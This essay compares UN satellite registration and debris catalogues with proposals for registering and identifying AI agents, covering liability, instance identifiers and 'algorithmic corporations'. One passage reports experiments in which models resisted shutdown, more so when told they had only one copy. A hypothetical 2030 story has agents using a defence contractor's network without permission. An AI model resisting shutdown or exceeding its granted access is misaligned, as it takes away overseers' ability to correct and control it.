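# Satellite registration and debris tracking as models for cataloguing deployed AI agents

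## Two records of what is in orbit, and the case for a record of AI agents

In satellite registration, states declare the objects they launch into space. Their declarations go into a register, which records who is responsible for each object, when it was launched and roughly where it went. The main register is the United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space. Debris tracking is a separate activity, in which surveillance networks use radars and telescopes to follow whatever is in orbit, whether or not anyone has declared it. Their measurements go into a catalogue, and some of the objects in it have no known owner. The best-known catalogue is the one the US military publishes on Space-Track.org.

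The two records have different gaps and different uses. A satellite can be missing from the register because nobody sent in the form, or from the catalogue because it is too small to see or because observers cannot tell that a faint dot is the same object they saw the day before. The register can help establish which government must pay for an accident, which radar cannot do, but a form filed after launch is little help in predicting where a satellite will be on a given day. Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The need to improve registration practices*, consider registration data useful for identifying objects but not for managing traffic in real time, because the orbital figures are too coarse and states do not update them regularly.

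Some researchers want a register of AI agents, which are software systems that act on somebody's behalf. Spaceflight has had both a record of declared objects and a record of observed ones for more than sixty years, and that history provides evidence of what each kind of record can and cannot do.

### From a voluntary list to a treaty

The astronomer Lubos Perek (1998), in *The 1976 Registration Convention*, traced the idea of registration to the need to know what objects are in outer space. Sputnik 1, the first satellite, went up in October 1957, and for the next four years the United Nations had no common public list of launches. Part B of the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), usually cited as resolution 1721 (XVI), called upon launching states to send information "promptly" to the UN's committee on outer space and asked the Secretary-General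 to keep a public registry of what they sent.

The UN has kept that register since 1962. At first it carried almost no legal weight. Simonetta Di Pippo, who directed the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) when she wrote *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016), explains that the resolution didn't specify what information states should provide or how. Each state decided for itself what to report and how often. The purpose was to inform the committee's discussions.

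Governments were more worried in those years that somebody would put nuclear weapons in orbit. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states to refrain from doing so, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the ban binding. The texts give little support to the idea that the register was meant for checking compliance. Part B of the 1961 resolution gives international cooperation as the reason for a registry, and Article IV does not mention registration. Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other states, but the treaty contains no such right for satellites orbiting the Earth. When a state registered a satellite, other states received its description of the satellite but no right to inspect it.

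The original plan was a single worldwide register at the UN. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, the declaration of legal principles that the General Assembly adopted in December 1963 shifted the emphasis to national registries. It also gave registration legal consequences by using those registries to determine which state has jurisdiction over an object. The Outer Space Treaty kept that idea. Three of its articles, reprinted in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002), matter for what follows.

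Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise what those companies do. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage an object causes to another party if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility used for the launch. Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If pieces come down in another country, that state is entitled to get them back, provided it supplies identifying data when asked.

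Article VIII presupposes a registry, but the treaty does not require states to set one up. The closest provision is Article XI, in which states agree to inform the Secretary-General and the public about their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". That wording leaves a reluctant state plenty of room to withhold information.

The Liability Convention, which opened for signature on 29 March 1972 and entered into force on 1 September that year, added detail to the rules on damage. If a space object injures people or damages property on the ground, or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not it was careless. If it damages another object in space, the claimant has to show fault. States have filed one claim under the convention, after the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 crashed in Canada in 1978. These rules made identification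 a practical problem, because a claimant who finds debris needs to know whose it is, and a voluntary register might not contain that information.

UNOOSA's *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, an introduction to the last treaty in the chain, describes the treaty as a response to that need, which states had expressed in the earlier agreements. The UN's legal subcommittee had worked on the Registration Convention since 1962. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 November 1974, and it entered into force on 15 September 1976. As of January 2026 it had 78 parties.

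The convention made registration, which had been voluntary, a duty, and it defined two terms. A *launching state* is a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch. A single satellite can have several, since the government that bought the launch, the one that flew the rocket and the one that owns the launch site may all qualify. A *state of registry* is the launching state that lists the object on its national registry. The convention allows only one, so when there are several launching states, they must agree which of them will register the object. The others are still liable for damage.

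The state of registry now enters the object in its own national registry, then sends a set of details to the UN, where UNOOSA adds them to the public register on behalf of the Secretary-General. States outside the convention can still report voluntarily under the 1961 resolution, and some do. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the register began as an aid to committee discussion and became a means of identifying which states bear responsibility and liability. UNOOSA says the register covers about 85 per cent of all satellites, probes and other functional craft ever launched.

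### The tracking catalogue

The catalogue is a product of military surveillance, not of any of these treaties. It is older than the register, since its entries go back to the first launch. A US military unit, the 18th Space Defense Squadron, maintains it and assigns the numbers. Object 1 is the rocket body that carried Sputnik into orbit, and Sputnik is object 2. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, the squadron tries to list every space object it is aware of, down to 6 to 10 centimetres in size.

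The official US registry is separate from this catalogue, though people often mistake the catalogue for it. The State Department has kept the registry since 1977 and reports to the UN. One government therefore keeps both kinds of record, in different departments and for different purposes. The timing also differs. The squadron enters an object once it knows the object is there, without waiting for UN registration, which can come days, weeks or sometimes longer after launch.

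Other countries track objects too. In its annual *Space Environment Report*, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) combines the American orbital data with a Russian data set that the Vimpel corporation and the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics maintain. ESA counts an object as catalogued only if a surveillance system has listed it and keeps its orbital elements up to date "for prolonged periods of time". (Orbital elements are the handful of numbers that describe the size, shape and tilt of an orbit and the object's place along it.) Observers must therefore find the object repeatedly and recognise it each time as the same one.

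That definition leaves two awkward groups of objects. ESA calls the first group "asserted" objects, which no surveillance system has reported but which engineers know from a mission's design must have existed. An example is a rocket stage that releases its satellite and fires its engine to re-enter the atmosphere before any radar has detected it several times. The second group is unidentified objects, which trackers can see but cannot trace to any launch. Their number is still rising, partly because new sensors pick up fragments that were previously too small to detect, and usually nobody can tell which break-up these came from.

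The Satellite Industry Association, a trade body, counted 4,434 satellites launched in 2025, up 65 per cent in one year, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). That is roughly 15 per cent of all the satellites that rockets have ever placed in orbit. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) lists 1,216 spacecraft for the first quarter of 2026, up from 902 in the same months of 2025.

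About 15,800 working satellites are in orbit, and surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects (ESA, 2026, updated 2 November). About two-thirds of the tracked objects are therefore dead satellites, spent rocket stages and debris. ESA's statistical model estimates that there are 68,450 objects larger than 10 centimetres, so many objects of that size are not in any catalogue.

Other careful counts differ from ESA's. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell (2026), in *Satellite statistics*, listed 16,810 active satellites on 17 September, about a thousand more than ESA did six weeks later, but fewer catalogued objects, at 34,641. ESA's use of more than one country's tracking data may explain part of the difference in catalogued objects. Counting active satellites also takes judgement, because outsiders have to infer whether a satellite is active from its behaviour or its operator's announcements.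 Of McDowell's active satellites, 11,114 belong to SpaceX's Starlink network. The UN designed its system when a handful of governments launched satellites one at a time, and it now deals mostly with one company's fleet.

### AI agents and three questions about them

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can take fairly general instructions, make a plan, and carry it out by itself with tools that affect the outside world. It might send an email, sign a contract, set up a website or run code that operates a machine. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works without a person directing each step. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who imagined telling a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The system would have to research the market, arrange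 suppliers and warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. At each step, it would deal with someone who had never met the user.

For example, a wholesaler of bicycle parts in Rotterdam might receive an order from an AI agent that negotiates the price by email, accepts the terms and has 600 lamps sent to a warehouse. The payment then fails. The email address has stopped working, and the warehouse belongs to a logistics firm that has never heard of the buyer.

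The wholesaler's first question is who is responsible. The candidates are the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acted (its principal), the company that runs the agent as a service (the deployer), and the company that built the underlying model (the developer). Which of them owes the money is a legal question that Hadfield leaves open. Legislatures might make the user or the developer strictly liable, or they might eventually treat agents as legal persons that can own property and be sued. Under any of these rules, the wholesaler has to be able to connect this agent to a name.

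The wholesaler also needs to know whom to contact. A lawsuit requires an address at which to serve legal papers. Hadfield's model is company registration, where the public record names someone who must accept the documents, so a creditor doesn't have to track down shareholders. The wholesaler may also want to quickly reach someone who can stop the agent before it orders from the next supplier. That person may be different from the one who accepts legal papers, and may even work for a different company.

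Finally, the wholesaler would like to know what else this agent has done, including whether other suppliers have lost money to it. Hadfield mentions past conduct only briefly, when proposing that authorities could revoke the registration of an agent that breaks the rules. But they could do so only if somebody could show that the agent in Rotterdam is the same one that caused trouble in Lyon.

In orbit, the register addresses the first question by naming a state. It helps with the second because the General Assembly has, since 2007, encouraged states to supply contact details for their national registries. The catalogue largely handles the third, since an object keeps its number from year to year and observers can build up a history of its movements without asking the owner. The work will probably be divided the same way for agents, because few owners will volunteer a record of their own agent's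 misdeeds.

That last step is an inference from one field to the other, and the comparison is not an established doctrine. Hadfield's precedents for registration are companies, land, cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities, but not spacecraft. The space treaties were written decades before anyone had to think about software that signs contracts. Experience with satellites is evidence about AI agents only where the two are alike in the relevant respect.

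Satellites are easier to track than AI agents. A satellite leaves the ground on a rocket that other countries can detect, it cannot copy itself, and gravity keeps it on a path regular enough that observers who see it today can work out where to look tomorrow. Even so, ESA has to leave out objects whose motion is too unpredictable for observers to match one sighting with the next. An agent has no such path, and it can run as many copies at once, stop, and start again on a different machine under a different account. A register of agents needs only a rule about who must declare them and some reason to obey it, but a catalogue would also need another way for observers to find an agent again and recognise it.

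## What counts as one entry

The Registration Convention counts each physical space object as one entry. If a company launches 60 identical satellites on one rocket, the state of registry files 60 entries. States have mostly kept to that rule for fifty years, although they disagree about rocket stages, fragments and small attachments. An AI agent has no physical body to count, so the choice of unit is much more open.

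### What a space object is

The convention requires states to register "space objects" but doesn't fully define the term. Article I says it includes "component parts of a space object as well as its launch vehicle" and the parts of that vehicle, which is circular. According to Hobe (2007), in *Spacecraft, Satellites and Space Objects*, negotiators tried to write a proper definition but had little success. Hobe explains that in practice lawyers use the term for anything people launch or try to launch into outer space, together with its components and launch vehicle. On that reading, a satellite, the rocket stage that carried it and the adaptor that joined them are all space objects, but it is still unclear whether they need one entry or three.

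National laws fill the gap in different ways. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) draws on answers from 46 states and one international organisation. Some governments had no definition of their own, a few had laws that mention "natural" as well as man-made objects, and one had a law extending to suborbital flights. Russian law, as Masson-Zwaan and colleagues describe it, covers objects that have circled the Earth at least once or gone further out. A draft revision would drop the one-orbit test and cover objects of any size or condition. ESA's policy for its own missions includes adaptors and fairings (the shells that protect a satellite during launch), and China's rules name launch vehicles and their parts.

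China and Russia do not register their rocket stages, according to Kobata (2023), in *Enhancing the Practice of Non-Functional Space Object Registration Utilizing SSA Data*. The United States, France, India, Japan, New Zealand and ESA do. In 2022 the UN received 49 registrations of launch vehicles or their parts, 19 of them from the United States and 17 from New Zealand. One spent rocket stage can therefore have an entry while another in a similar orbit has none, because different countries launched them.

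In 1983 Japan's ministries agreed to register only satellites, partly because the Soviet Union left out rocket stages and nobody had complained. Japan also had no means of tracking objects that emit no radio signals. Later, a Japanese company began lobbying for a debris-removal business. Old rocket stages were attractive targets, but removing one is legally risky when it is unclear which state has jurisdiction over it. The government already planned to register stages from future launches, and in November 2018 it also registered 76 stages from past launches, along with their debris. Officials relied on the American tracking catalogue for the details. The legal definition hadn't changed since 1983, but the entries were now useful for debris removal.

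States have no common practice for registering the fragments of a satellite that breaks up. Some legal scholars think the component-parts clause lets a state choose between registering each piece and adding a note about the break-up to the original entry. Japan's X-ray telescope ASTRO-H broke up in 2016, about a month after launch, and US trackers reported 11 objects on almost the same path. Japan had not yet registered the telescope. In 2017 it sent the UN a single notification covering both the satellite and its failure, and it never registered the pieces individually. The American catalogue lists the pieces separately even though they all have the same owner, as it should, because a satellite operator has to avoid every one.

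Some objects are missing from the register because a state regarded them as part of something else. McDowell's *Unregistered Satellites*, a table of launches up to the end of 2016, lists several kinds. States had left out 43 instrument packages or subsatellites (small satellites released from larger ones) because they did not consider them full payloads. Another 11 payloads were aboard a vehicle such as the International Space Station, awaiting deployment, and one had never separated from the object it was attached to. The United States also deliberately catalogued two secret, manoeuvrable spacecraft as debris and did not register them. It registered four others in the series, but only as debris. If the rules treat some objects as less important, an operator with something to hide has a reason to describe an important object as a minor one.

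### Constellations

A constellation is a fleet of satellites that provides one service, such as internet access, under one operator. States register each satellite separately, although an engineer could reasonably call the fleet a single system. So far, states have coped with the numbers. The UN Secretariat's *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022) counts about 2,350 satellites launched since 2015 for constellations of more than 1,000, and reports that states had registered 94 per cent of them by the end of 2021. The United Kingdom and the United States, which had the two largest fleets to register, started filing more often and sending spreadsheets.

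The entries often don't record that a satellite belongs to a constellation, so UN staff have to work that out from Space-Track, press reports and enthusiasts' websites. Someone with only the register could look up any one Starlink satellite but could not tell which satellites make up Starlink.

Governments have asked UNOOSA whether they should register satellites in a constellation individually or by the batch. In *Discussion paper by the Chair of the Working Group* (2022), the chair of the space treaties working group at the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) rejected a single entry for the whole constellation because each launch can involve different launching states. Suppose a British company launches its first batch from Kazakhstan and its second from India. Kazakhstan is a launching state only for the first batch, and India only for the second. If one of the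 satellites later damages another country's spacecraft, the claimant has to identify the satellite before it can work out which governments might owe compensation.

Masson-Zwaan and colleagues also advise against giving up the object-by-object approach, because both liability and salvage (recovering or removing a spacecraft that no longer works) depend on identifying the individual object. A firm that wants to tow away a dead satellite needs permission from the state with jurisdiction over it, as the Japanese company's interest in old rocket stages showed.

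The chair's alternative was to keep the individual entries and connect them. The entry for the first satellite would name the planned constellation, its operator and an emergency contact, and every later entry would refer back to it. The operator could also supply a current list of the whole fleet, including satellites that had failed or burned up. According to COPUOS's *Draft report* (2023), the working group agreed only that states could consider adding the operator's details, a contact for the national registry and web links when they register a satellite in a constellation.

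The approach works less well for very small objects. In 2019 a small satellite released about 100 "sprites", which were too small for anyone to track and stayed in orbit only briefly. They appear in none of the UN's reference sources, and no state registered them. The helpers that an AI agent starts for a single job are more like the sprites than like Starlink satellites, because they are numerous, short-lived and hard for outsiders to see.

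### Instances and their identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for a unit of AI. It proposes the *instance*, which is one user's history of interaction with a *system*, or roughly one chat session. A system is a model together with the software that runs it for users, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4. An instance's user can be a person, a group or another piece of software, so when one agent starts another, the new agent is a separate instance.

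They chose the instance as the unit because two instances of the same system can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. One instance also doesn't affect another unless they communicate or act on something they share, such as a bank account. An aircraft's tail number is a close comparison. It identifies one aeroplane and leads to its maintenance history, but the same file can also hold information that applies to every aeroplane of that type.

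Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier of the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Instances of the same system share the first part and differ in the second. An agent ID consists of this identifier plus any information the deployer attaches to it.

| What happens | Identifier | Link to earlier identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user starts a new session | New instance identifier | None |
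| A user reloads a saved session | The original identifier | None needed |
| A user regenerates an answer and carries on from both versions | A separate identifier for each branch | To the ancestor they share |
| A user combines existing instances into a composite | New identifier for the composite | To each of its constituents |
| A user fine-tunes the system, training it further on new data | New system identifier | To the original system's identifier |

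The rule on reloading is tentative. A reloaded session still contains the old conversation, so any earlier incident may help explain what it does next. Chan and colleagues would accept a new identifier as long as it linked to the old one. Branches need separate identifiers because they can behave differently after the split. A composite needs a new one because the instances combined in it can keep running alongside it.

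These links make the choice of unit less important. As Chan and colleagues note, a branch could count as a new instance or as a continuation of the old one, and if it is linked to its ancestor, anyone who looked it up would find the same history either way. The COPUOS chair's plan for constellations relies on the same idea. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, and has each of them make fraudulent phone calls. Descendant links run from the first agent to its sub-agents and ancestor links run back, so the police could start with one call and find the user behind all of them.

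A user can break the links quite easily. Someone who copies the text of an old session into a new one gets much the same agent with a clean record, without using the deployer's reloading function. A user can also write a program that queries two deployers' instances and merges the answers, and neither deployer would detect the composite. Deployers could search a user's sessions for similar text, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. The pieces of ASTRO-H were easier to connect because they were on almost the same path as the telescope, and anyone with a good enough radar could see where they had come from.

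### Thin and thick identity

Two AI agents may be separate instances and still act as one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI. *Thin identity* ties each AI action to a human principal, much as banks must know whose money they are moving. *Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

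Thin identity is meant to hold people responsible. Arbel and colleagues think this will often be too little, because people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They want the law to be able to act on the agent itself, for instance by seizing its funds or refusing it a licence. For this to work, an agent must behave as though it has goals and change its behaviour when a penalty would interfere with those goals, but it does not have to be conscious. The penalty also has to fall on the right agent.

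They explain the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court has to tell the two apart. But if both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the court can deter them only by punishing both, as if they were one agent. The number of agents therefore depends on how the twins' goals fit together, and nobody can find it by counting bodies.

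Seventeen copies of a model raise the same problem. If they all pursue the same outcome regardless of which copy survives, deleting the copy that did wrong is hardly a penalty. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published in 2025. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The evidence is fairly weak, since such a warning could increase resistance for other reasons, but it suggests that nobody should assume each copy acts only to protect itself.

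Copies of one model start out identical but acquire their own tasks and memories, so they may come to pursue different goals and can even work against each other. Agents built on different companies' models can cooperate so closely that they act as one. An agent's weights, instructions and memories can also be replaced gradually until nothing of the original is left. Hardware doesn't reliably identify an agent either, because a single conversation may move between chips in several data centres.

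Incidents are harder to investigate when the agents involved are short-lived. Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent enlists many others, and they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of those agents no longer exist. The logs contain a name and build number for the agent that approved the connection, but nobody admits to having run it.

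Thick identity makes a poor basis for a register because a registrar can check a user's name or a model's version but can't look up an agent's goals, which may change soon after registration. Arbel and colleagues instead propose that the law create an "algorithmic corporation", owned by people and run by AIs, whose members would decide among themselves whom to trust. Thin identity is more practical, but it still requires a way to tell AIs apart. Otherwise, an investigator could blame one user for what another user's agent did.

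### Counting one request

Suppose a user's agent spawns 17 copies of itself, as in the story by Arbel and colleagues. They do not count all the other agents, so suppose it also calls 3 agents built on a second company's model and 10 built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A register of principals would need 1 entry, because every agent is working for the same user. A register of models would need 3. A register of instances would need 31, for the original agent, its 17 copies and the 13 others.

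If users make a million such requests a day, the register of instances grows by 31 million entries a day. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues report that the UN's online index had about 16,500 registered objects by June 2024, after more than sixty years of spaceflight. The register of instances would add that many entries every 46 seconds. The register of models would still have 3 entries. The register of principals would gain at most a million entries on the first day, and none when the same people came back the next day.

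Computers can easily store 31 million lines a day. But registering a satellite takes work by officials in the state of registry and at the UN, and nobody could do that work for an agent that exists for twenty minutes. The deployer's software would have to create each entry, and no person would ever read most of them.

The total would be far smaller if only some instances needed an entry. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts people. If only the original agent in the example ever places an order, the other 30 could go without an entry. Similarly, under Russia's one-orbit test, an object needs no entry if it neither completes an orbit nor goes further out. However, a minor agent may do the damage, as may have happened in the story. A user who wanted to avoid attention could also give the risky work to a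 helper that counts as a component, which would be like listing a spacecraft as debris.

The best unit depends on what somebody wants to find out. The bicycle-parts wholesaler in Rotterdam, whose customer's payment failed, needs the name of a principal. A list of models would be useless, and a list of instances would help only if the right instance led to a person. But if researchers discover that the open-weight model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, everyone who uses that model needs a warning, and an entry for the model is the natural place to put it.

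Stopping an agent while it is causing trouble requires identifying the instance. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends things to buy or watch and then, unknown to its user, begins flooding discussion forums with spam. Several websites report the same ID to the deployer, which investigates and shuts that agent down. If the websites could report only the user, the deployer might have to stop everything that user was running. If they could report only the model, the deployer would not know which of its customers' agents was at fault.

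All three units provide a weak record of past conduct. An instance that cheated a supplier in Lyon may have ended before its successor wrote to Rotterdam, and the successor would have a new identifier with no misconduct recorded under it. A principal's record lasts longer, but it combines a firm's one badly behaved agent with hundreds of reliable ones. A model's record covers the agents of everyone who uses the model. The wholesaler would need either links between instances that users could not easily break or something close to thick identity.

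A single entry for the whole swarm, like the constellation entry that the COPUOS chair rejected, would hide differences in who runs the agents and who can stop them. One company runs 18 of the 31 agents and can stop them. It has no power over the 3 that run on the second company's model, and the 10 open-weight agents may be running on the user's own computer. An entry for a constellation would similarly hide that its satellites had different launching states.

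A narrower group would lose much less. The 18 instances of the first model have the same principal, deployer and system, so one entry could cover all of them when they start. Grouping the rest the same way gives 3 entries for the request, each naming both the user and the model. The user's next request could use the same entries, so the total would depend on how many people use agents and how many systems they use, rather than on how often an agent copies itself.

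Satellites launched in one batch also start out much alike, but states register them separately because each may spend years in orbit and any one of them may collide with something or need removing. Copies of an agent can also come to behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of the 18. But most copies finish their work and disappear without incident, so a separate public entry for each is hard to justify. The deployer could instead put an instance identifier on every message and keep the matching logs, so that a complaint could be traced to the right copy. This works only if somebody keeps the logs, and for the 10 open-weight agents, the user may be the only one who can.

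## Who must register, and who answers for the entry

A register entry is useful to the person looking it up only if it leads to somebody who has to respond. In space law, the responder is always a state, but which state depends on the duty. One state registers a satellite and keeps authority over it, several may have to pay for damage it causes, and another may have to supervise the company that operates it.

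### One state registers, several may pay

Suppose a Norwegian company buys a launch from an American rocket firm, and the rocket takes off from New Zealand. The treaty definition of a launching state mentions only states, so governments have to decide whether a company's launch or purchase counts as their own. If it does, all three countries are launching states, because Norway procured the launch, the United States carried it out and New Zealand provided the territory. The owner's country usually registers the satellite, so assume the three states choose Norway.

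Registration gives Norway jurisdiction and control. Tăiatu and Hobe, in *Registration of Space Objects*, compare this with the registration of ships and aircraft, which extends a country's law to them when they leave its territory. The Registration Convention also lets the launching states agree separately on jurisdiction and control, so Norway could share some of its authority with the other two.

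Norway registers the satellite, but the other launching states may also have to pay for damage. If a fuel tank from the launch falls through a warehouse roof in Brazil, liability is absolute, meaning it applies even if nobody was careless, and Brazil can claim the full amount from any of the three launching states. The state that pays can seek contributions from the others. Any prior agreement between them on how to split the bill doesn't limit what Brazil can claim. The main defence is that the claimant's side caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose.

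If the satellite hits a Brazilian satellite instead, Brazil has to prove fault. This is much harder, because the Liability Convention does not define fault and there are no binding traffic rules for orbit. Damage on the ground requires no proof of fault because the people there took no part in spaceflight, whereas satellite operators chose to accept some of its risks.

The owner of the warehouse cannot bring a claim under the convention directly. Brazil's government has to present it within one year of the damage or of identifying the liable state. To do so, it needs to find at least one launching state, and the register can help with that, though it doesn't decide who is liable.

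Suppose the Norwegian company sells the working satellite to a firm in Indonesia. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, Indonesia must authorise and supervise what its firm does. Norway is still the state of registry. Norway, the United States and New Zealand remain liable, because the sale does not change who launched the satellite. New Zealand may therefore owe a great deal for a satellite it has no power over, while Indonesia, which can give orders to the operator, may owe nothing under the Liability Convention.

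This division protects victims, because the list of liable states is fixed at launch and nobody can shorten it by selling the satellite. It is less fair to the launching states, which have to trust every later owner.

### Unclaimed satellites and changes of owner

The convention requires launching states to agree on a registrant but provides no default if they fail to. Tăiatu and Hobe note that it also specifies no consequences for a state that ignores its obligations. The cases of INTELSAT and INMARSAT, two international satellite organisations, illustrate what can happen as a result.

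The United States, where INTELSAT had its headquarters, registered all of INTELSAT's satellites until 1981 and then stopped. INMARSAT was based in London. The United Kingdom acknowledged that INMARSAT's satellites existed but told the UN that it was neither their launching state nor their state of registry. The convention allows an intergovernmental organisation to accept the treaty's duties and keep its own registry. ESA did so, but INTELSAT and INMARSAT did not.

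The Netherlands later denied being the state of registry for satellites belonging to New Skies, a company based there. Several New Skies and INMARSAT satellites had flown on Ariane rockets, which made France a possible registrant. France filed thorough records of its launches but left these satellites out, presumably because it did not regard them as French. Each government could point to another with a better reason to register them.

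Sometimes more than one state registers the same satellite despite the one-registrant rule, as France and Germany did with their two joint Symphonie satellites. In other cases the registrant is not the country most people would expect. China registered Nigeria's NigComSat and ten previously unregistered satellites that it had launched for the American-run Iridium network. Unless the governments agreed otherwise, this gave China jurisdiction over spacecraft that a foreign company was operating.

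Changes of sovereignty and ownership also complicate registration. Britain's registrations of Hong Kong satellites passed to China after the handover in July 1997. The operators stayed the same, but a different government now had authority over them. Such a transfer fits the convention if the new state was also a launching state, for instance because it supplied the rocket.

The registration rules don't provide for a sale to a country that took no part in the launch, because only a launching state can be the state of registry. A Swedish buyer acquired the British broadcasting satellite Marcopolo 1 and renamed it Sirius 1, and in 1999 its registration moved to Sweden. Sweden had not launched the satellite, and buying it years later is not the same as procuring its launch, so on a strict reading Sweden could not be the state of registry. The transfer still made practical sense because it put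 the satellite under the government that could regulate its owner. Britain remained a launching state, and so remained liable for the satellite after the transfer.

Missions today can involve far more countries. Payload's *International Partnerships Complicate Space Registry, State Says* quotes Ryan Guglietta of the US State Department's Office of Space Affairs as saying that a single mission may have "10 multinational touches", from building the spacecraft to providing the launch site. Officials have to coordinate with the operator and other governments to get complete information about a mission. Guglietta also asked what happens when a spacecraft registered to one country attaches itself to an object registered to another. Each object has a valid entry, but the entries do not settle which country is responsible for the pair while they are joined.

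### Who launches an AI agent

In the Rotterdam example, the principal, the deployer and the developer could each count as the party behind the order. So could the host (any cloud company that supplied the computers) and the parent agent, if another agent started this one.

The definition of a launching state offers a rough way to sort the parties behind an agent. The principal procures the agent's work, the deployer launches the agent, and the host provides the facility. The developer is more like a satellite's manufacturer, whose country does not become a launching state just because the satellite was built there. A parent agent could not be a registrant unless the law made it a legal person, so the entry for any agent it started would need to name the principal further up the chain.

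Comparing the developer to a satellite manufacturer understates the developer's role. A satellite's builder usually has little control over where it goes once it is in orbit, whereas a model's training affects every decision the agent makes. The developer may also be the deployer. Exempting developers from registration would therefore be a poor reason to exempt them from liability.

Courts can already choose among these parties when they can identify them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument. In the same year, a US court allowed a claim that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the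 public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The defendants in these cases, a deployer, a software supplier and a developer, were all easy to find.

Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to grant it. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to "one or more identified legal persons".

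### A name and an address

Hadfield bases the case for registration on how lawsuits begin. A claimant needs somewhere to deliver the papers and a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. Jurisdiction over an individual often depends on their home address. A company can sue and be sued because it has registered with the state and named a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf.

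Early AI agents did not need anything similar. Hadfield points out that in mid-2025 agents such as OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card details, so each purchase was tied to a person. The companies building agents want to remove that step so that an agent can work for days by itself. Sellers would then no longer receive the user's identity with the payment.

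The contents of a registry depend on whom the law holds liable. Hadfield argues that if legislatures make users or developers strictly liable, they must also require a public link between each agent and an accountable person or business. If they make agents legal persons, the registry must instead identify the agent itself and connect it to its own assets and obligations. Hadfield adds that such an agent would need property or insurance to pay claims. Private registries could help people who had joined the same scheme, but everyone else would need a public one.

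The simplest version of this proposal requires a named human or ordinary company for every agent. The wholesaler looks up the agent, finds a firm in Antwerp and sends it the bill. This requires no new kind of legal person and, as under the space rule, a recognised legal actor is always responsible for the machine. But the firm may have given a sensible instruction and had no practical way to foresee what the agent did. Making it pay would compensate the wholesaler but might not make the next agent behave better.

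### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, an AI-run company that could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The owner gives an AI manager a digital key, which the manager can use to act for the A-corp and to give other AIs narrower permissions. One copy might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. An investigator could trace a purchase through these permissions to the A-corp and its owner, even if the copy that made it had stopped running.

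The wholesaler benefits most from the rule that the A-corp can't disown its agents' actions. When an employee of an ordinary company does something wrong, the company can sometimes argue that the act fell outside the employee's job. Arbel and colleagues would not allow that defence, because the law would recognise only the A-corp, not the AIs inside it. If an AI used a valid permission to order 600 lamps, the law would treat the order as the A-corp's own.

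The A-corp may not be able to pay for the lamps. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than their stake. If the lamps cost €9,000 and the A-corp has €500 in the bank, the wholesaler knows whom to sue but recovers only €500, unless a court holds the owner personally liable. Courts can do this when an owner puts too little money into a company, mixes its funds with personal ones or uses it to hide a fraud.

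Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for the shield. Making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody, and people are more likely to use A-corps if doing so protects their savings. Both reasons concern incentives, and neither helps a victim whose damages go unpaid. They are open to removing the shield if experience shows that it works badly.

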